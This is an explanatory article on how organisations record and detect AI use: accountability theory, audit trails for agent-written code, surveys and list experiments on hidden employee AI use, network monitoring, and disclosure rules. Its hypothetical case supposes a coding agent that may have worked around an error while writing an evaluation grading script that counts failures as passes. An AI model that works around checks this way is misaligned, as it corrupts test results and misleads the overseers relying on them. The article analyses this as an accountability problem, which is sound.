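# Tracking the use of AI tools inside organisations

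## What a record of AI use must be able to answer

Tracking the use of AI tools inside an organisation means recording which AI systems contributed to a piece of work, what they contributed and who checked the result. The work may be a report, a credit decision or a computer program. Some organisations survey their staff or watch network traffic. Others ask people to declare AI assistance, keep logs of what AI systems do, label code that a model wrote, or require a sign-off, in which a named person states that they take responsibility for the work. Even together, these methods miss some AI use, because employees also use AI tools without their employer's approval or knowledge (shadow AI).

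Companies that develop AI models have their own reason to keep such records: an error that one model introduces can pass into the testing or training of the next. Their models now help write evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Models also produce synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model instead of collected from people or the world. Both are examples of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to carry out the research and engineering behind AI systems.

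How much a record must contain depends on who will ask about the work later and what they can do with the answer.

### Accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, and writers on governance still use this definition. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition applies easily to a company, where an engineer answers to a manager and the company answers to customers and regulators.

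Accountability differs from voluntarily sharing information because it carries the possibility of consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still prompt a parliament to act. Bovens also requires a specific forum. Publishing documents for the general public is transparency, which helps a forum do its work but does not amount to accountability. By this standard, a company with excellent logs is well informed but not accountable if nobody outside its engineering team has a right to ask about them.

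The relation is harder to apply in large organisations, where many people contribute to a decision and an outsider can rarely tell who did what. A forum may respond by holding the whole organisation liable, or its head, or any member it can reach, or each person in proportion to their own contribution. Bovens considers the last of these the fairest. It also needs the most detailed record, because the record must show what each person did, whereas a court can fine a company without learning which employee made the mistake. Organisations also answer to several forums at once. Auditors, courts and professional bodies want different information and judge by different standards, so a log kept for one of them may be of little use to another.

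An AI model cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. It can generate an explanation on request, but it cannot lose its job or pay damages, so a record that names only the model does not identify an accountable actor. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of the terms of service for AI coding tools, reports that these terms treat whatever the tool does as an extension of the user's intent and leave the user responsible for the output, however much the tool did on its own. The paper proposes recording separately who initiated an action, who approved the plan, who executed the change and who merged or deployed it.

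### A hypothetical case: the faulty grading script

Suppose a company is testing a new AI model before release. A short program, or script, compares the model's answers with the correct ones and marks each as a pass or a failure. An agent writes most of the script. Agents are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. They read files, write and run code, and try again when something breaks. The agent's work goes into a commit, which is a recorded set of changes to a code base, with an author and a message. An employee then merges the commit, accepting it into the code that everyone shares.

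The company relies on the script for three months. Some of the scores appear in a system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Then a colleague notices that the script marks some failures as passes.

The bug may have arisen because the person who asked for the script described the pass mark wrongly, or because the agent copied the mistake from an older script or hit an error and worked around it. The employee who merged the code may have read it carefully and missed the problem, or may not have opened it. These explanations call for different repairs and make different people answerable to the forum.

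### Disclosure, attribution, provenance and audit trail

People often use these words interchangeably. In the grading case they would give an investigator very different things.

Disclosure is a statement by the user that AI helped with a piece of work. It might be a ticked box or a sentence in a commit message. It depends on the user's honesty and memory, and it may record only that AI was used.

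Attribution assigns each part of the work to the person or model that produced it, for example 180 lines to the agent and 20 to the employee. Software already stores an author for every commit, but the same division of labour can be recorded under a different author's name depending on the product. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the documentation of four coding agents and finds that vendors fill in names in opposite ways. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the human who assigned the task as co-author. Anthropic's Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the human's own account, with a label in the text. On commits, it names the agent in a trailer, a structured line at the end of the message, which the user can switch off.

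Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of code, text or data. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web's main standards body, W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. Attribution is one part of provenance in this scheme, along with identifying the object and representing the steps that led to it. The grading script's provenance would include any older script the agent copied from.

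An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions and approvals from which someone can reconstruct events. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) distinguish it from published documents such as system cards, which describe a system at one moment, and from engineers' tools for tracking data and code versions, which often omit who approved a change and why. They also require the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect whether an entry was later altered. One way to achieve this is to store in each entry a digital fingerprint computed from the previous entry. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the sequence of events but not their cause. It could show that the employee merged the script two minutes after the agent's own tests passed, but someone would need to interview the employee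 to find out whether the tests were the reason.

A complete history also does not settle whether the merge was a reasonable step. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes provenance (where a thing came from) and traceability (how things relate to one another) from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the next step. Only a check of justifiability can end in a refusal. If the company had required evidence that the script agreed with human graders on a sample of answers, the lack of that evidence would have been a reason not to merge.

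### The investigator's questions

Someone looking into the grading script would have to ask at least the following:

- Who requested the change, and under whose identity did the agent act?
- Which model wrote it, in which version and with which settings?
- What instructions did the model receive?
- What did it read, and what did it run?
- Who reviewed the result, and what did they check?
- What else did the same model touch?

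A record of AI use must show who made the original request. One agent can pass part of a task to another, so a log that holds only the final step will identify the second agent but not the person who started the chain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. It recommends documenting who first initiated an action, and whether the agent was using a particular employee's account and permissions or a separate identity of its own.

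A product name doesn't identify the model precisely enough. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for the exact version of both the model and the surrounding system, because investigators need it to rerun the events and to group incidents with a common source. Even a version number can mislead, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and configuration, any of which can change while the number stays the same. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems and found none that records a fingerprint of this whole combination by default. In one pipeline that had approved a release, the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the only remaining identifier was the same for two different releases.

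Instructions matter because they show whether the request was bad or the agent carried it out badly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early statement of the case for logging, argued that activity logs let an investigator tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. If the prompt for the grading script read "count blank answers as passes for now", investigators can quickly turn from the agent to the person who typed it, and to whoever was supposed to remove the temporary rule.

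If the prompt was sound, the investigator has to follow the agent's steps. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information it encountered) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly). They then match each kind of information to the causes it can help identify. A user's prompt helps only with contextual factors. The agent's responses, actions and reasoning traces (the text it generates while working towards an action) help with all three. Reasoning traces need careful interpretation because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what produced its answer. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a list of the tools the agent had cannot replace a list of those it used. For example, the agent may have had permission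 to run the script against a set of hand-graded answers but never done so.

Ordinary records contain little about review. Farrag and Saber start from almost the same situation, in which a developer approves an agent's change that later fails. They searched 121 archived items of product documentation and contract terms for any trace of whether the check took place. An approval shows that someone with the authority to approve did so, but nothing in the material they collected records that the user did the checking that the terms require. Reviewers seem to want better records. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they valued clear statements of ownership and of where the code came from when they judged AI-written changes, and that they were more likely to withhold approval while doubts remained. The survey relied on self-reports and did not observe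 respondents reviewing code.

Finding out what else the model wrote means starting from a model version and searching for all its output, whereas the other questions trace the script back to its origins. The company needs to do this as soon as it suspects that the model tends to produce this bug. The search only works if every project records the model under the same identifier. The company also needs a list of the test results that passed through the script, including those in the system card.

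A gap in any of these places can cause problems. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states the point formally. When a machine checks a log against a rule, and a field the check requires is missing from every relevant entry, the outcome is undecidable, written ⊥, rather than "comply" or "violate". Suppose the company requires that someone other than the requester approve every grading script. If the log has no field for the requester, nobody can tell from it whether any script met the rule, however many entries it has. The paper does not present this as a deep result, and the result covers only what the log alone supports. Old messages or a good memory may still supply the missing information, but an organisation chooses its fields before it knows which incident it will have to explain.

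### What the record is for

To find the cause of the faulty script, an investigator needs the prompts, files, model version and settings such as the random seed to rerun the agent's session, but hardly needs to know who the employee was. Recording names can even hinder the investigation, because people who fear punishment report less. European aviation law, which Pustozerova and colleagues hold up as a model, combines a duty to report occurrences with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of the reporter. In Bovens's account, by contrast, the possibility of sanctions pushes organisations to look for better ways of working. The two approaches are compatible if the company faces the sanction and the individual is protected, though a company that removes the names from its only copy of the record cannot restore them later.

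To assign responsibility, an organisation needs a record of who was involved, what authority each person had, and the order of events. The order matters because an approval given before the test results means something different from one given after. The organisation also needs proof that nobody has edited the list of approvals, since the people with access to a log may be the people it implicates. That proof matters more here than the full text of the agent's reasoning.

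For legal compliance, the law determines how much detail a record needs, and it may require little. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and requires those logs to be retained for at least six months, under provisions that start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues note that these provisions prescribe no specific fields for an agent's tool calls or for tasks it delegates, and that six months may pass before anyone recognises a slow-building problem. Farrag and Saber add that nothing in the Act's classification places coding agents among high-risk systems. The company in the example could meet all its logging duties and still be unable to explain its script.

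An organisation may also want to measure its dependence on AI, for instance to learn how much work would stop if a supplier withdrew a model. This requires consistent coverage of many cases, but no prompts or names. A few missing entries barely change the total, whereas a single missing entry can prevent the investigator of the grading script from finding out what happened.

These demands conflict, and keeping everything creates its own problems, because full logs contain personal data and trade secrets and can be used for surveillance of staff. Ezell and colleagues suggest including a redacted version in the incident report, while the developer keeps the complete logs for a limited period and gives investigators access on request.

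The most common record, a declaration that AI was or was not involved, looks useful for some purposes and very weak for others. It satisfies a rule that requires only disclosure. Totals over thousands of commits give a rough measure of how widespread AI use is, though not of how much the AI did, and they stop being useful once nearly everyone ticks "yes". A declaration helps a little with establishing responsibility, because the person who made it has put their name to the work. An investigator looking for the cause of a problem learns from it only that there may be logs somewhere. If the company searched its declarations for other work the same model had touched, it would get every piece of AI-assisted work it had, from every model and version, in no useful order.

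## Finding AI use that nobody declared

An employer can look for undeclared AI use by surveying staff anonymously or by checking for the traces that AI tools leave on networks, devices and bills. A survey can estimate how common undeclared use is. Traces can sometimes identify the person and the tool, but they rarely show what the AI contributed to a particular piece of work.

### Direct surveys

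*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the widely quoted figure that 57% of employees hide their use of AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG funded the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed an online questionnaire. The researchers matched the samples to national populations by age, gender and region.

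The 57% figure covers only people who use AI at work. About 32,000 of the 48,340 people surveyed had jobs, and about 27% of those employees said they never use it at work. If all the other employees answered the questions on concealment, 57% of AI users is about 42% of all employees.

The 57% figure also combines two questions. The researchers asked how often respondents had avoided revealing their use of AI tools, which 61% said they had done at least rarely, and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own, which 55% said they had done at least rarely. The headline figure looks like an average of the two. It can't be the share who had done either, because that would be at least 61%. It includes people who once polished an email with a chatbot and didn't mention it, as well as people who submit AI-written reports every week. Leaving out those who answered "rarely" reduces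 the shares for the two questions to 42% and 39%.

Lenovo's press release *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* reports a survey of 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 staff. Lenovo, which sells computers and managed security services, ran the survey in December 2025 and January 2026. More than 70% of respondents used AI weekly, and up to a third operated outside the IT department's oversight. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the range as one-fifth to one-third. Lenovo's title calls 70% of enterprise AI uncontrolled, but that figure matches the share of employees who use AI weekly, whether or not the IT department oversees it. The release does not give the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether "beyond IT oversight" means that the employer had banned the tool, had not considered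 it, or had approved it without managing it.

The highest of these figures comes from *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), published by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing technical incidents. In April 2026, the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Japan. All worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Among those who had used AI for work, 66% said they had used tools they believed company policy did not allow, though some may have been wrong about the policy. The figure is not a share of all office workers, as the title suggests.

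PagerDuty's respondents were also not necessarily hiding their AI use. Of those who had broken the rules as they understood them, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. If they answered accurately, many of their employers already knew. In answer to a separate question, a much lower share, 38%, said they had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing the AI's help.

Software companies have sponsored several other surveys with different questions. Fortune (2026) reported on WalkMe's survey of 2,037 US workers, and Fortune (2025) reported on Ivanti's. EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* includes the result from Gusto, a payroll company.

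| What respondents admitted | Who the percentage covers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools they believed were not allowed | Office workers who had used AI for work | 66% | PagerDuty |
| Avoiding disclosure, or presenting AI content as their own (two questions combined) | Employees who use AI | 57% | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Using AI without telling a supervisor | US employees | 45% | Gusto, in EMARKETER |
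| Sharing AI-assisted work without disclosure | Office workers at large companies | 38% | PagerDuty |
| Passing off AI-generated work as their own | US workers | 32.5% | WalkMe, in Fortune |
| Keeping AI use secret from the employer | Workers | Nearly a third | Ivanti, in Fortune |
| Working with AI outside IT oversight | Employees of large organisations | One-fifth to one-third | Lenovo |

These behaviours overlap only partly. An employee who uses an approved chatbot to write a report and presents it as their own work is hiding their AI use, but this is not shadow AI. Shadow AI can also be used openly, as when an employee tells their manager about a free tool that the IT department has never assessed. Averaging the rows would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning. The trend is also hard to interpret. WalkMe's figure for passing off AI work as one's own fell from 48.7% in 2025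 to 32.5% in 2026, which could mean that people disclose more or that they now see AI-assisted work as their own.

The polling company Gallup has a better measure of general AI use, from a panel recruited by random sampling instead of relying on volunteers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported 50%, 28% and 13% for February, from a sample of 23,717.

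Gallup's figures cover both approved and unapproved use, but they help put the other figures in proportion. If PagerDuty's 66% applied to every AI user in the United States, about 35% of US employees would have used a tool they thought was forbidden. The true share is probably different because PagerDuty surveyed only office workers at large companies. Lenovo's figure for weekly use, over 70%, is more than twice Gallup's 32% for a similar frequency, which suggests that a survey of large enterprises in several countries is a poor guide to the whole workforce.

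An employer can survey its own staff, though they may be less candid with it than with a stranger. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) covers eleven teams in one software organisation, which commissioned the study and used a member of staff as interviewer. The study could not measure how much this affected the answers. Its question about company policy also combined knowing the rules with obeying them. Respondents could choose "Yes, and follows it", but had no option for knowing the policy and ignoring it.

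### Indirect questions

Even in an anonymous survey, people may give answers they think others would approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Indirect questions reduce the pressure to do this by letting respondents answer without revealing their own behaviour.

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. The first group sees perhaps four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I used an AI tool that my employer has not approved". Everyone reports how many statements are true for them, but not which ones.

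Because the groups were formed at random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages. Suppose the average count is 1.8 without the sensitive statement and 2.3 with it. Each person for whom the sensitive statement is true adds exactly one to their own count, so the difference in averages is the estimated share of such people:

2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, or 50%.

A list experiment is much less precise than a direct question, because the harmless statements add random variation to the answers. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 62%. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. The list experiment would need roughly 16,000 respondents to match that.

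*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2013) sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. Respondents must include the sensitive statement in their count when it is true of them, and its presence must not change how they count the others. A count of five reveals that the sensitive statement is true of the respondent, so researchers avoid lists on which most people would agree with every statement.

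Aronow and colleagues also show how to recover some of the lost precision by adding the direct question for everyone. The researcher accepts every "yes" and uses the list only to estimate how many people who said "no" were hiding the behaviour. If 30% admit the behaviour, and the list averages differ by 0.2 among the other 70%, the combined estimate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.44, or 44%. The method assumes that nobody falsely claims the behaviour. If employees exaggerate their AI use to please an employer, the estimate comes out too high.

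Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much people conceal. In *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) analysed thirty years of list experiments and often found a bias below ten percentage points. The 1,000-person list experiment described above could easily miss a bias of that size. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such techniques, adds that indirect questions can confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive.

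*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the method on AI use among people who complete research tasks for pay on the platform Prolific. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study (confidence interval 8.7% to 14.3%). The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%). Its interval is wider even though it had 1,996 respondents, each of whom answered two lists. The difference between the estimates could easily be due to chance.

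The same researchers also examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers, and matched the times of the conversations to the times of the tasks. Of these workers, 68.4% had help from ChatGPT with at least one task. They were experienced workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they are not comparable with the survey sample. But about 63% of the survey sample also used it weekly. If those people behaved like the donors, about 43% of the whole sample would have used AI on at least one task, three times the list estimate.

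Some of that gap may come from forgetting, since the donors averaged about 1,700 tasks each. Some may come from errors in the matching. An AI model labelled whether each conversation had helped with the task, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 test tasks. A single wrong label is enough to count a worker as having used AI. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that the list experiment uncovered most of the hidden use.

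The histories also showed that AI had helped with only 1% of the tasks, and that 5% of the workers did 64% of the AI-assisted ones. A company could therefore find that most of its employees have used undeclared AI at some point while very little of its work depends on it. The share of work that depends on AI usually matters more to an investigator, and ordinary surveys do not measure it.

Another indirect method is to ask people about their peers. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, while the students' estimate for their peers was about 90%. The paper attributes the gap largely to social desirability bias, based on students' explanations for it. Kale told The Hechinger Report that students do not want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work.

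Imas, interviewed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), thinks the true share is much closer to 90%, but acknowledges that the researchers had no record of actual use to check against. Imas describes the question as being about a representative friend, so if 60% of students use AI, the typical student does, and nearly everyone could truthfully answer "yes". Students may also be more likely to notice friends who use AI than friends who don't. The gap is good evidence that students find the subject awkward, but it doesn't establish how many of them use AI. In a workplace where managers encourage AI, the gap could run in the opposite direction.

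### Technical discovery

An employer that needs to know which tools are in use, and by whom, has to look at its own systems. It usually starts with network traffic. When a laptop connects to an AI service, the company's network equipment can record the service's address, the time and the amount of data sent. Security staff compare the addresses with a list of known AI services. Encryption normally hides the text of the conversation, but a company can install software on its own devices that lets it decrypt the traffic.

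Without decryption, a record of a visit to a chatbot's website does not show whether someone was summarising a customer contract or asking for a recipe. It also may not show whether they used a personal or a company account, because both can use the same address. The list of known services goes out of date as new ones appear.

Undeclared AI use is hardest to detect on equipment that the company does not control. An employee can photograph a document with a personal phone, get an answer over the mobile network and type it into a work computer, and none of the phone's traffic will cross the company's network. In PagerDuty's survey, half said they had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI. A model that runs entirely on a laptop also sends no requests that the network could record.

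Network monitoring can miss AI features inside approved software. If a word processor or customer database gains a writing assistant, the assistant's requests may go to the same supplier, over the same connection, as ordinary use of the product. To find this use, someone has to check which features each supplier has switched on and whether its administrative logs record them separately.

An employer can get more detail by installing a browser extension that records visits to AI sites, blocks uploads or captures the text that staff paste into a prompt. The employer can also list the extensions that employees have installed themselves, some of which are AI assistants that can read every page the user opens. Both methods cover only browsers that the company manages, so they miss desktop applications and coding agents that run in a terminal. Missing the coding agents matters if the company is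 trying to trace something like the faulty grading script.

Expense claims show who paid for an AI subscription and claimed the money back. They are easy to search and require no new monitoring, but they miss free tools, which Gillespie and colleagues found most employees use. A search can also miss a paid tool if the claim describes it vaguely, for example as "software".

Account logs, where they exist, are the most informative of these sources. The administrator of a company's AI accounts can often see who used the service, when and how much, and sometimes the prompts themselves. Sign-in systems may also show which outside services an employee has connected to a work email address. Personal accounts do not appear in these records, and each supplier's log covers only its own service. Sehgal and colleagues had this last problem even with volunteers who handed over their histories, since 76.5%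 of them also used another AI service more than once a month.

Looking for signs of AI in the finished work is a weak substitute. Prolific's tool for detecting AI-written answers checks only open-ended questions, while about half of the AI-assisted tasks involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers. Human checking did no better. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions had forbidden AI and the researchers running the study had decided whether to pay, and the researchers paid for all 60.

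Combining sources reduces the gaps. An expense claim for a subscription can lead to an account that the network list missed, and an anonymous survey can indicate how much people use AI on personal phones. But even a good combination answers only a few of an investigator's questions. For the grading script, it might show that an employee's laptop contacted a particular AI service on the afternoon of the commit, but usually not which version of the model replied, what the employee asked it, or whether any of the reply ended up in the script.

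### The case for monitoring and its costs

Employers have good reasons to look for undeclared AI use. In PagerDuty's survey, 34% of respondents had entered customer data into public AI tools, and 31% had entered financial information. The company may be unable to get that data back or find out who has seen it. Undeclared use can also leave a company answerable to a client for mistakes it didn't know how to look for. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) gives the example of the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which apologised after an A$440,000 report for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors. Lenovo also notes the problem of different teams paying for tools that do the same job.

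Employers that ban AI still need to check whether employees are using it. Gillespie and colleagues found that uploading sensitive material and similar breaches were most common among employees whose organisations had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy. Part of that difference comes from the survey question, because employees cannot break a policy that does not exist. Organisations that handle sensitive data may also be more likely to impose a ban. The comparison gives employers little reason to assume that a ban has worked, although it does not prove that bans cause misuse.

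Closer monitoring of AI use reveals more of employees' private matters to their employer. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes with their managers, sometimes from a work computer during a break. A system that captures every prompt will store those questions alongside the customer data it was meant to protect. Among employees of organisations that use AI, 42% told Gillespie and colleagues that AI tools had increased the monitoring and surveillance of staff. The researchers warn that such controls can damage trust if employees take them as a sign of distrust. Staff who expect to be watched may switch to their phones, and the employer's logs will then miss some of their AI use.

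The law in many countries limits how employers may monitor staff. Under the European Union's data protection rules, monitoring needs a legal basis and must be proportionate to its purpose. An employee's consent is seldom enough, because few people can freely refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of a worker's privacy. His employer had read his messages, and the national courts had not properly examined whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring. New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, internet use or telephone calls.

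Some countries also give employees a collective say in monitoring. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which is elected by staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court declined to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the data in those accounts. Company accounts with usage logs would give the employer a much better record of AI use, but would be more likely to require the council's agreement.

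An employer can limit the intrusion by collecting less. To find unapproved services, it may need only their addresses and the number of people using them. It can keep prompts only from systems where an error would be serious, restrict who may read them and delete them after a fixed period. However, it may then lack a prompt needed to explain an incident.

### When usage counts become targets

Some employers count AI use because they want more of it. They pay for licences and want to know whether anyone uses them, or they believe staff need to try the tools to learn what they can do. A common measure is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI suppliers use to measure and bill for use. Some technology companies display these counts on internal leaderboards. Others have brought AI use into performance reviews. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in April 2025 that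 the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews.

Once a count of AI use affects someone's standing or pay, they have a reason to raise it. An employee can paste in a long document when one paragraph would do, ask an agent to repeat a task, or leave several agents running on work that nobody needs. The log will record all of this correctly but will still be a poor guide to how much the company's work depends on AI, because an engineer who solves a problem with one short prompt appears to use AI less than a colleague who wastes a million tokens on it.

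Pressure to use AI can distort surveys too. Imas expects employees to overstate their use where the employer encourages it, the reverse of the pattern among students. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it several times a week. A manager's support may well lead people to use AI more, but it may also make them more willing to say they do.

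Both distortions can exist in the same company. An employee may use extra tokens in the approved tool to meet a target while doing confidential work in a private account that they find more useful. The leaderboard would then overstate their use of one product and miss the other. Reporting totals by team and keeping them out of individual reviews gives employees less reason to inflate them and reveals less about each person. But team totals don't show who used a tool on a particular piece of work, so an employer that needs to know must keep a separate, restricted log or ask the person who did the work.

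## Asking people to declare AI assistance

An employer that asks staff to declare AI use has to decide which uses staff must report, what a declaration must say, who will read it, and what happens to people who declare and people who don't. Publishers, courts and companies have made these choices very differently.

### Rules in use

Many disclosure rules treat using AI to create content differently from using it to improve content. Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to report text, images and translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited the result heavily. They don't have to report using AI to edit their own writing. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in the first paragraph of a filing that contains AI-generated content, but a lawyer who considers an AI tool's suggestions and makes the changes by hand need not declare them. The Association for Computing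 Machinery, a large scientific society, requires authors to disclose any use of generative AI to create content, and tells them to disclose if they are in doubt.

This boundary can leave out important help. An analyst might ask a chatbot which customers to exclude from a study and then type the filter themselves. Nothing in the file is AI-generated, although the chatbot's answer could change the result. Broader rules can cover trivial help. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that two other societies, AAAI and IEEE, ask authors to disclose any generative AI use but give them little guidance on when to do so. Taken literally, that includes asking a chatbot for a synonym.

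One study of 65 computer science conferences found that 35 had disclosure rules, 29 of which borrowed closely from a professional society's policy. None of the four societies it examined gave specific guidance on what a disclosure statement must contain. The ACM's sample sentence includes the tool's name and the kinds of content it generated, but not whether anyone checked that content. The British government's procurement guidance suggests that departments ask bidders whether they used AI to write a tender and, if so, whether they checked the answers. The replies do not affect the bidder's score.

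In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, recommends much more detail. He asks authors to state which model they used, which section or theorem it helped with, and whether they used it to explore ideas, prove results or review the work. He also asks authors who used no AI to say so, because silence is ambiguous. For the faulty grading script, a comparable statement might read: "An agent wrote the comparison function. I checked 50 of its verdicts against hand-graded answers, none of them blank." An investigator who read this would know to try blank answers first.

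The reader of a declaration also needs some power to act on it. Netflix expects its production partners to tell their contact at the company about any intended use of generative AI, and some uses need written approval, so the contact can stop a use before it happens. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that scientific journals usually ask for a statement in the methods or acknowledgements section of the finished paper, and only a few collect it in the submission system or cover letter. Every reader can see a statement in the acknowledgements, but by then the editor has already accepted the paper.

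Disclosure rules seem to achieve little when they aren't enforced. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required AI disclosure. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer was assigned were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One paper's authors admitted that they had never read their own submission. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls the rule vague and reports that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, while only a few of the well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful. The preprint server arXiv has a harsher penalty, but for failing to check a model's output. According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, arXiv bans authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence of this failure, even if they disclosed their AI use.

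### What honesty costs

People who declare AI use risk losing trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people and firms that disclosed AI use than in those that did not. Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Adding that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output, did not help.

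Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. Disclosure is sure to reduce trust by some amount, D, while silence risks a larger loss, E, if the AI use is exposed, which happens with probability p. Silence therefore loses less trust on average if p × E is smaller than D. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, this holds whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. That chance can be very low, as it was for the online workers whom Sehgal and colleagues studied.

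In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and they were right. In an earlier poster on the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), observers rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got help from another source or no help at all, so the penalty was specific to AI.

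The same researchers also ran a hiring task with a real incentive to choose well, and participants who did not use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. This suggests that the penalty depends partly on who is judging, and two experiments with software engineers support this.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed engineers identical code and varied only the description of how its author had produced it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The average rating fell by about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.31). The effect was −0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and almost zero (−0.02) among those who had.

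In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author was junior or senior and whether the commit message disclosed AI use. Disclosure did not detectably change ratings of the author's competence (d = −0.07), and the confidence interval ruled out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues had found. Junior authors, however, received lower ratings than senior ones for the same code.

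Some of Butler and colleagues' participants may have missed the disclosure, which would hide a real penalty. The researchers did not ask each participant whether they had seen it. At least some had, because reviewers mentioned AI unprompted in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label, against 7 of 236 on code without it. The label described a human author who had used a tool, so the study does not show how reviewers would treat a change that an agent had written alone.

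How people judge AI use also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people were much less critical of AI help with practical work such as coding than with social tasks, where using AI made a person seem to care less. The experiments with engineers may therefore understate how harshly people would judge a manager who admitted that a chatbot wrote a condolence letter to an employee.

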